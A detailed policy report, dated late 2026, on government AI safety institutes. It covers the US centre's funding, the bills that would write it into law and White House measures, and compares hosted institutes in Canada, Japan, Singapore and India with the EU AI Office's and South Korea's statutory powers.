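In June the president issued an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their models for examination. Like the existing agreements, the order relied on cooperation. Reuters later reported that the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. In July Transformer, citing other reporting, called the centre's expected role in the new voluntary standards "crucial". Such an order can give the centre more models to test, but a later president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's.

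The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, the day of the renaming order. The signatories were Trump, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Indian Defense News, the companies promised to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of frontier models during training and deployment
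- maintain safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unauthorised access to technical systems
- keep internal monitoring teams and commission independent outside assessments
- set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord called these commitments "morally binding", so no court can enforce them. They could still help, because a board committee with a written audit report would find it awkward to ignore a serious weakness, and the report might be useful evidence in a later lawsuit or investigation.

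The published terms gave CAISSI no role in checking compliance, and AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told AP that the government evaluators' mission was unclear if companies were also setting up their own systems and hiring outsiders. A company can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and end the contract. A government tester does not depend on that contract, but it also needs the company to grant access. The centre could usefully set standards for the auditors or check some of their work, but the accord did not assign it either task.

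Trump announced the third measure, a Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduced his announcement, which named four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War
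- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office

None came from the Commerce Department or CAISSI. The force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public, and reports to Trump and Wiles. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force had 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027.

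Its charter also includes a review of how companies and agencies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. The centre's staff could contribute a lot, since they have just written guidance on the subject. But the review is meant to find improvements under "existing authorities", so a duty on companies to report incidents might need a separate proposal to Congress.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, saw the appointment of Clayton and Michael as a sign that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security. He told AP that this favoured secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is unavoidable when testing a model's ability to attack government networks, but it is much harder to justify for another kind of test that the AP article discussed, whether an agent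 can book a flight without making a costly mistake.

### The centre's money in fiscal 2026

Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress settled NIST's funding only in January. The House approved the spending package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, by the budget newsletter writer fedbudgetguy, records that Trump signed it on 23 January. The agencies then had 45 days to produce spending plans, so managers at the centre might have waited until March, more than five months into the fiscal year, to learn exactly what they could spend.

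NIST received $1.85 billion in total. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the explanatory statement with the act directed "no less than" $55 million of this to AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to the centre. The $55 million was a minimum, but the $10 million was the most NIST could give the centre from this allocation. Under this wording, NIST could have given the centre $6 million and spent the other $49 million on AI projects elsewhere in the agency.

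The package did offer some protection, because agencies needed the appropriations committees' approval to cut the programmes listed in the explanatory statement or redirect their funding. That rule is most useful when Congress has specified an exact sum. If an allocation has a maximum but no minimum, it is hard to say what would count as a cut.

The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. Transformer spread the loan evenly over two years to reach a budget of about $15 million for 2026:

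$10 million appropriation + ($10 million loan ÷ 2 years) = $15 million

A loan helps with a shortage of computing power this year, but it is a weak basis for hiring permanent staff. NIST may also have to repay it from later budgets.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre's $10 million appropriation was the same as in each of the previous two fiscal years, although the centre had signed more agreements and taken on more tasks in that period.

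### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The administration asked for a large increase in the centre's budget and deep cuts to its parent agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) gives the figures. It lists the centre's existing budget as $11.0 million, slightly above the $10 million in the explanatory statement, and does not explain the difference.

| US$ million | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
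|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 | No separate figure |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| NIST total without local projects chosen by Congress | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| NIST total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The request would fund tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, along with studies of Chinese frontier models. The stated purpose of the money was to speed up innovation and spread American AI around the world. The centre would therefore get more money for testing but also face more pressure to promote the industry it tests.

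Cuts to NIST's other laboratory programmes would fund the increase. If the centre's budget is part of the laboratory line, as the layout of the request suggests, funding for those programmes would fall from $832.9 million to $701.2 million, or about 16%. The centre relies on NIST's measurement experts and shares some projects with them, so the cuts could remove some of the expertise that makes the agency a good host.

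In May the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $1 billion for NIST's research account. The *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) allocates $274.6 million of this to local research projects that members of Congress chose. The committee's Democrats calculated that the other $725 million was $119 million less than the year before. The committee thus rejected most of the cuts to NIST as a whole, but gave its laboratories slightly less than even the administration wanted.

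The bill's paragraph on NIST research does not mention the centre, so the bill alone does not show whether the House supported the $28 million. The centre could still receive money, since its 2026 figure came from the explanatory statement and not from the act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies, but that summary gives no figure for the centre. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and in November AP still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

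In April, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, urged the House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the centre above the 2026 level, but did not propose an amount. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to AP.

### Three attempts at codification

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the House science committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that he would introduce a bill to write the centre into law. He conceded that it had kept many of the same functions under both presidents, but he thought it unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and wanted an agency with a long-term mission. He also saw the centre's evaluations as tools for industry regulators, who would otherwise each need their own AI laboratory.

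Kratsios agreed at the same hearing that codification was an important part of the administration's plans. He wanted the centre to focus on standards, which he called NIST's strength and a way to help AI spread through many industries. His emphasis had changed by a second hearing in July, the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" for testing and evaluation, and that it needed to attract talented specialists, whom private companies could easily pay more, for temporary "tours of duty".

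Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals:

| | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte, with support from both parties | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn, from both parties |
| Functions | Broadly the centre's current work, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation | Voluntary standards, model evaluations and monitoring of AI progress; oversight of licensed auditors | Voluntary standards, tests, tools for simulated attacks and defence, and methods for identifying AI-generated content |
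| Host body | NIST, with a study of alternatives | Commerce Department, outside NIST under one section | NIST |
| Sum authorised for the centre | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No figure in MeriTalk's account |
| Status in early December 2026 | Through committee on 25 June; no sign of a vote by the full House | Published in June as a draft for comment; not introduced by July | Introduced on 26 February; no sign of a vote by the full Senate |

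These proposals can still pass after the November election, because the old Congress continues until 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The Senate proposal has already lapsed once. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it never became law, and the senators reintroduced the proposal in February 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Much of the bill has little to do with testing models, such as prize competitions and a requirement to publish at least 20 scientific datasets. Adding such provisions can attract more supporters, but it also gives more people a reason to object.

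This problem is severe in the draft Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft runs to nearly 270 pages and would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. It would also bar states from making their own laws on the development of frontier models, though they could still regulate models after deployment. Most Democrats found this restriction too broad, according to Transformer, and the sponsors tried to pass other parts separately.

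One section of the draft would move the centre out of NIST and give it a new role, licensing independent organisations to audit frontier models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow its recommendations and would keep the final decision on release. Having the centre decide who is competent to inspect a model would fill one gap in the White House accord, under which companies commission the outside assessments themselves.

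H.R. 9363 is much narrower. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Transformer argued that codification would also protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. Protection from closure might well reassure applicants, but to prevent another halt in publishing, the bill would need to include a duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous or confidential details.

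### The $20 million ceiling

Obernolte called the sum in his bill "insufficient". At the committee's session on 25 June, he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He explained that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, and that the figure should be clearer before the bill reached the full House. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

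There was also a procedural reason, according to two people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Transformer. They said a House rule stops an introduced bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million for the centre, and that this rule had blocked amendments for a larger sum before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call instead reported that Obernolte offered his amendment and withdrew it. Both accounts fit the warning from the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, that members should authorise the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress" on the bill.

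Babin said he supported a higher figure, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the $100 million. The disagreement was mainly about how to get the bill through the House. Accepting $20 million made sense for a sponsor who wanted a unanimous vote in June and hoped to raise the sum later.

But the compromise could weaken the centre's case for more money when appropriators set its yearly budget. The administration has requested $28 million for 2027, more than the $20 million in the bill. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, the centre would have a firmer legal position, but a member who wanted to reject the president's increase could point out that Congress had just approved a lower level.

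Obernolte's $100 million is also an estimate, as he admitted. He repeated in July that the centre would need "closer to" that amount once its responsibilities were settled. The amount depends heavily on what Congress asks the centre to do, because licensing auditors and testing every major model before release would need far more staff than writing voluntary standards and evaluating a few models a year.

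### Whether the centre should leave NIST

H.R. 9363 would order a study of whether to move the centre to another office in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there, and whether it needs more powers and money. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had discussed a more radical move, to the Department of Energy, War or State.

People who want to move the centre worry that the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, may not welcome a report that would delay an important product. Among the other possible hosts, the Department of Energy has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the Department of War knows more about military uses, and the Department of State knows more about diplomacy. But each would bring its own bias. A military host, for example, would probably take cyber weapons seriously and keep even more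 of the results secret.

NIST's advantage is its reputation with companies and scientists. It has worked on technical standards for more than a century, and ARI called it a "trusted and impartial leader" in the field in its letter. Developers may also be more willing to give an unreleased model to a measurement agency than to a department that could use it in war. The Trump administration's plan to have senior officials report to the White House could damage that trust, even though the centre would formally stay at NIST.

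A separate agency within the Commerce Department would have its own head and could ask for its own budget line. It would no longer compete for money with NIST's work on atomic clocks and chemical measurements. But it would have to build or buy the administrative services that NIST now provides, which is expensive for an organisation with $10 million a year. Bullock did not expect a move soon, but he thought an accident or a jump in capabilities could make Congress act quickly after a long period of doing little.

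## Canada, Japan, Singapore and India: institutes built on existing organisations

Canada, Japan, Singapore and India each attached their AI safety institute to an existing organisation, much as the United States put CAISI inside NIST. Canada's institute is an office in the industry ministry and pays other organisations to do much of its research. Japan's is part of a government technology agency. Singapore designated an existing university research centre as its institute. India runs its institute from a government programme office, which coordinates work at universities and elsewhere.

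None of the four institutes has a founding statute. Each relies on its host to employ people, hold money and sign agreements, so the host's other duties and the politicians it answers to strongly influence what the institute does.

### Canada: a ministry office that funds outside research

The Canadian government promised money for an institute in its April 2024 budget. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched it on 12 November inside his own ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute had an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. The C$2.4 billion also mentioned in the announcement was the federal budget's whole package for AI.

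CIFAR, a Canadian organisation outside the government that funds research around the world, received C$27 million of the C$50 million to run a programme in which scientists propose the projects. The remaining C$23 million has to cover the ministry's office and a second set of projects, which the government chooses and the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research agency, carries out. If the C$50 million and CIFAR's C$27 million cover the same five years, the office and the NRC share about C$4.6 million a year.

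The Canadian AI Safety Institute's job is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced systems and act on them. Its page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, mentions fraud and impersonation as well as systems that could escape human oversight. This mandate is broad enough to include most AI research that a ministry might want to fund.

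The early projects were correspondingly varied. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament, lists ten CIFAR grants from June 2025 and two longer projects from November 2025. One longer project is about AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other is about models that handle dialects badly. The NRC had begun 13 projects on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents.

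Little of this resembles AISI's work on unreleased models. At the launch, an official told The Logic anonymously that the government had not yet decided which risks to test for, or whether to test systems before release. The institute took part in the international network's joint tests, and with Australia it led the network's research on AI-generated content. Its first blog post, about what evaluators should disclose, came out in July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch.

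Canada has had a separate minister for AI, Evan Solomon, since May 2025, but the institute stayed in ISED, where OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) still listed it in July 2026. In February 2026, there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. In response, the government said in March that Solomon would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office.

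Solomon said in CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) that by April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. He did not say what the protocols were. If they were the company's rules for reporting dangerous users, reviewing them was more like an inspection than a test of a model's capabilities. OpenAI cooperated even though the institute could not compel it to, probably because Solomon was threatening tougher measures.

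The institute's funding also grew in 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June, promised C$50 million to expand the institute's research, risk tracking and model evaluations, but that passage gives no period, so the yearly increase is hard to state. On 3 December Solomon announced C$2 million for research on cyber defence (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). It is unclear whether this comes out of the June money, so adding the three sums to get C$102 million could count the C$2 million twice.

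### Japan: one agency, twelve ministries

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024, just over three months after the Bletchley summit. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced it jointly with the Cabinet Office and the host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) named Akiko Murakami as director. IPA, a public agency supervised by METI, also works on cyber security and runs national examinations for IT engineers. By July 2026, the institute's slides used the name Innovation Platform Agency for the host, also abbreviated IPA.

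IPA houses the institute but does not set its policy alone. The Japan AI Safety Institute's slides (2026) show two levels of control. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses individual projects. Five technical organisations and twelve ministries take part, including the ministries for defence, health and agriculture. In December 2024, Hiramoto counted ten ministries in *AI safety initiative in Japan* (2024).

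The Japan AI Safety Institute's mandate is to study and promote methods and standards for evaluating AI safety. In September 2024 it published two guides, one on what an evaluation should cover and the other on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guides help companies test their own products but do not give the government its own results. A later report by the institute (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025) still listed in-house evaluation capability among its plans.

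Much of the technical work happens at the partner organisations. In September 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) listed a project at the National Institute of Informatics on automated attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. RIKEN, a large public research institute, was studying how adversarial attacks work, and IPA was surveying trends in AI security. The list makes the institute look bigger than it is, because it includes projects that other organisations run.

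In December 2025 Japan's government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). That suggests ministers saw the original team as too small. The government does not appear to have published a separate budget for the institute. IPA's budget is a poor substitute because it also pays for the agency's examinations and cyber security work.

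### Singapore and India: a university centre and a network

In May 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms and also promotes the digital industry, designated the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. Lam Kwok Yan, a computer scientist at the university who led the centre, also became head of the institute. Its mandate covered testing, safer design and deployment of models, checks on AI-generated content, and scientific advice on policy.

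The centre dates from 2022, when IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it S$50 million. The government committed that money two years before it created the safety institute, and for a wider programme that included privacy technology, so it was not the institute's budget. Designating the centre as the safety institute brought no comparable new sum, but it gave the existing researchers an official role in the international network.

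Singapore has used that role well. Singapore and Britain led the network's tests of models in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to ISED's briefing. The results, which the network published in June 2025, suggested that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. Singapore has a practical interest in the subject because it has four official languages, while an American developer might give it much less attention. The tests also suited a small institute because partners elsewhere could supply native speakers.

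India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion over five years. Most of that money is for computing, start-ups and other ways to develop the industry. The mission's "safe and trusted AI" component, which includes the institute, received ₹204.6 million over the five years (roughly US$2.5 million at 2024 exchange rates), or about 0.2% of the total. The announcement did not give the institute its own budget or name a director.

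The institute is designed as a hub in the programme office, with universities and other partners doing the research. Before the institute existed, the mission had chosen eight projects of this kind, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The office was still inviting institutions to join in May 2025. That November, the government published AI governance guidelines that assigned the institute research, testing and technical advice, so its responsibilities grew faster than its published funding. India was not a founding member of the international network, which limited its part in the joint tests.

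### Whose staff, whose signature and whose money

Few people work only for one of these institutes. ISED civil servants staff the Canadian office, while the researchers on its projects work for the NRC, universities or Canada's three national AI institutes, Amii, Mila and Vector. Singapore's researchers work for the university. The Japanese institute's leaders also held other posts, according to biographies from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). In May 2025 Murakami was also group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings, an insurance company, and Kenji Hiramoto, a deputy director, also ran a digital centre at IPA. Another deputy had come from the Cabinet's cyber security centre.

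Part-time leaders bring useful contacts and cost less than full-time ones. An insurer is also a less worrying second employer than an AI developer, although it may buy the products that the institute writes guidance about.

The host organisation usually has to sign an institute's formal agreements. Canada's memorandum with Australia on AI safety, for example, is between the two countries' industry departments, because an office inside a ministry has no separate legal identity. ISED's briefing describes a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, as the institute's agreement, but the ministry would have to keep any promises in it. The agency that hosts Japan's institute and the university that hosts Singapore's can make contracts in their own names. The IndiaAI office is in Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company that the IT ministry controls.

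A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know who promises confidentiality and who will see the model. AISI can answer both questions for a single team. An institute that spreads its work over several universities may need separate terms with each, and academics generally want to publish their findings. Hosted institutes are therefore better placed to study public models and testing methods than commercial secrets, unless they also have their own secure team.

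Canada's government controls some of its institute's money more tightly than the rest. It directs the NRC's projects and can change their subjects fairly easily. The C$27 million for CIFAR is subject to a contribution agreement, which sets conditions for a payment to an outside organisation. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) says a council of experts guides the CIFAR programme, starting with the priorities in the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A minister who wanted to move this money to cyber security would have to renegotiate the agreement or wait for it to end. The agreement therefore partly protects this research from ministers, though only for a few years.

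In Japan, the Cabinet Office's council makes it harder for METI on its own to redirect the institute. Singapore's government decides whether to renew the centre's grant, and the university decides whether the centre's researchers keep their posts. India's IT ministry controls the mission that funds the institute, and could move money to or from safety work without closing the institute.

### What a host saves

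Singapore could set up its institute quickly because its government only had to give an existing centre new tasks. Japan also had a working institute within months, in an agency that already had offices, payroll and experience in cyber security. But Canada took seven months to go from budget to launch, even with a ministry and several research organisations ready to help. Using an existing organisation means the government doesn't have to set up a new one, but it still has to decide what the institute is for.

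The savings are largest for research. Canada can pay for part of a laboratory's time and use equipment and specialists that others have already funded. According to The Logic, some of CIFAR's money was to help the three national AI institutes hire staff scientists. These scientists can work on safety while staying close to university colleagues, which may appeal to people who would not take a civil service job.

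An established host also gives researchers more job security, because many of them could stay on and work on other projects if a minister closed the institute. That should help with recruitment, but it also makes the institute easier to close.

### What a host costs

The most serious problem is that the host organisation may want AI to succeed commercially. Canada's strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help Canadian AI companies grow into "champions". It names Cohere among the country's leading developers. The institute has an agreement with Cohere on safety research and testing, but it works inside a ministry that wants the company to do well. A critical report on Cohere's models would therefore be awkward for the ministry. There is no evidence that the ministry has suppressed such a report, but the institute has no duty to publish, so outsiders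 might not know if it had.

The research side has a milder conflict of interest. CIFAR's expert council includes representatives of CIFAR, the NRC and the three national AI institutes, which are among the organisations doing the work. These representatives know the field well, and research funders often rely on people like them. They are less suited to asking whether the government should spend more on its own testers and less on grants. CIFAR advertised three places for other members, which could help if at least one went to somebody with no stake in the funding.

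The second weakness is small teams. The Canadian government's main descriptions of the institute don't give a headcount, but *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes building a five-person safety group at Amii, one of the institute's partners, in 2025. Five people can do good research, but they cannot also test every important model, answer a minister's urgent questions and travel to international meetings. Dividing 20 people among four organisations gives a country less capacity than a single team of 20, because each group has its own managers and priorities.

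Partnerships abroad can make up for some of this. Canada and AISI agreed in July 2025 to spend C$1 million on research into alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The British and Canadian governments renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A few Canadian specialists could probably learn more about frontier testing by working at AISI for a year than by building a laboratory alone. Like Australia, Canada would still depend on AISI's access to American models.

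A host can also limit an institute's reach. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, a University of Toronto commentary written before the launch, warned that an institute inside a single department would have less authority and that Canadian departments find it very hard to share data. It recommended partnerships across government and possibly legal powers to compel access to models or block their release, perhaps through the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the institute got neither power.

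Canada's access to Anthropic's Mythos gives the warning some support. The government obtained the model in June 2026 through its cyber security centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The centre was a sensible choice because the programme was for finding weaknesses in important computer systems. But Mythos was one of the most capable models, and evaluating such models was the safety institute's job. The institute could use the access only if it and the centre cooperated, despite having different ministers and different rules on secrecy.

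Involving twelve ministries, as Japan does, is one way to address this, because a health or defence official can raise a problem directly. It also adds coordination work for the institute's secretariat, which already handles planning, budgets, public relations and international work. Because the staff is small, preparing for committees leaves less time to build the evaluation capability that Japan said it still needed.

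## The European Union and South Korea: bodies whose tasks are set in law

The European Union's AI Office and South Korea's AI Safety Institute both appear in legislation, but the executive set up each body before the legislature passed the relevant act. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, the power to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows a minister to run a safety institute, but gives the powers over companies to the ministry itself.

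### The AI Office's legal position

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the European AI Office by its own decision, without a vote in the European Parliament. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the office part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, from 21 February. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office", a category of administrative unit in the EU's financial rules. In legal form it resembles AISI, a team inside a ministry.

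EU negotiators agreed the content of the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted to prepare for enforcement before the Act was adopted. It told the AI Office to develop methods for evaluating models, investigate possible breaches and help draft the detailed rules. It also told the office to support the EU's competitiveness and the faster development and use of trustworthy AI. The Commission thus gave one office the jobs of testing AI and promoting it, which Britain had separated a few months earlier.

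The *EU AI Act* then wrote the enforcement work into law. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission "shall entrust" this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers but cannot use them themselves.

The office still has no legal identity of its own. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the office means the Commission. Article 88 also leaves the Commission free to organise its staff, so it could split or merge the office by changing its own decision. But it could not give up supervising developers unless the Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Act.

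### From a document request to a fine

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, though it exempts free and open-source models unless they carry "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

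An investigation would normally start with documents. Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation it must already keep, or for any other information needed to check compliance. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that this covers a model's capabilities and the developer's risk assessments. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (text of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

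If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission may appoint outside experts for this, according to its *Article 92* page. It may also request access to the model through an API, which lets software send the model questions, or through other means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. AISI and the American centre have no such power.

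Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* sets out. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

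The Act calls all of these measures requests, but Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It has the right to a hearing before it is fined and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Two delays limit these powers over frontier models. The developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance.

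The office's power is also limited before a model's release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of knowing that it will, so the office may hear about a model before launch, but its power to test applies mainly afterward. AISI has less power but has often seen models earlier, when the developer can still fix problems before release.

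By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation, a recall or a fine under these articles. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, because the first steps are letters and meetings that the Commission does not have to publicise, and a company has good reason to cooperate before the process goes further. Nobody yet knows how an American developer would respond to a recall that the White House opposed.

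### Staff and money from inside the Commission

The founding decision sets neither a headcount nor a budget for the office. Under Article 8, permanent officials come from within DG CONNECT, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The department pays for other staff by redirecting administrative money from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. The programme's AI budget covers the office's operating costs. The office's enforcement work therefore draws on the same fund as projects to spread the use of AI.

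Redeployment is a quick way to find lawyers and policy officials, but few people at the Commission had tested an advanced model. An AFP report carried by Daily Sabah (2024) in May described a planned office of technology experts, lawyers and economists. The office has to compete with AI companies to hire the technology experts. Under the decision, it must follow the Commission's internal processes, with no pay exception like the one AISI obtained.

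The office can use outside experts under Article 92, and it works on testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, an existing team of Commission scientists. The Act also requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the office needs more powers and resources. That report is a weak substitute for a budget, because the Commission would be judging its own staffing and the Act does not oblige anyone to provide more money.

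### South Korea's institute in a research laboratory

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, six months after hosting the Seoul summit. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. Officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan before choosing this design, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. They planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology.

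The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper blamed the staff shortage partly on the institute's position as an ETRI affiliate, and compared its staffing with AISI's, which was about 130. Kim, the first director, stressed that the institute was not a regulator.

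The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page now shows a similar three-part structure. One section classifies risks, evaluates AI and builds the equipment for doing so. Another handles policy and international work, and the third does basic research. According to its *AI Safety Policy* page, the institute also advises on national security risks and supports a government committee on AI policy. This is a lot of work for 30 people, and it resembles what the hosted institutes in Canada and Japan do without a law that sets their tasks.

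### What the Basic Act permits

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, about a month after the institute opened, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 deals with the institute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, wrote in the introduction to its *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) that the law "establishes" an AI safety research institute, but the clause appears to be weaker than that.

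According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary on the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice's Electronic Portal, the science minister "may establish" the institute and the government "may provide" funding for it. If this unofficial paraphrase is accurate, the law permits but does not require the government to run and fund an institute, so a future minister could legally close it, or the government could legally give it no money.

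The summary lists six tasks:

- defining and analysing risks to safety
- researching safety policy
- studying standards and methods for assessing safety
- researching safety technology and its standardisation
- working with other countries
- supporting the safe operation of AI systems

None of these tasks gives the institute a right to see a company's model. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, recommends that the Assembly amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate systems already in use. Supporting "safe operation" might cover such tests, but a company that did not want them could easily dispute that interpretation.

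The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the compulsory powers. Under Article 32, companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and send the ministry their results. If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand data, inspect premises and order the company to correct the problem, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about US$21,000.

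South Korea's maximum fine would matter little to a frontier developer. The EU's €15 million fine is more than 700 times higher, and large companies can be fined more. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reported that the ministry had promised a year's grace before imposing any fines, so the first could not come before January 2027. An order to stop breaking the law, and the publicity around it, would probably worry a company more than the fine.

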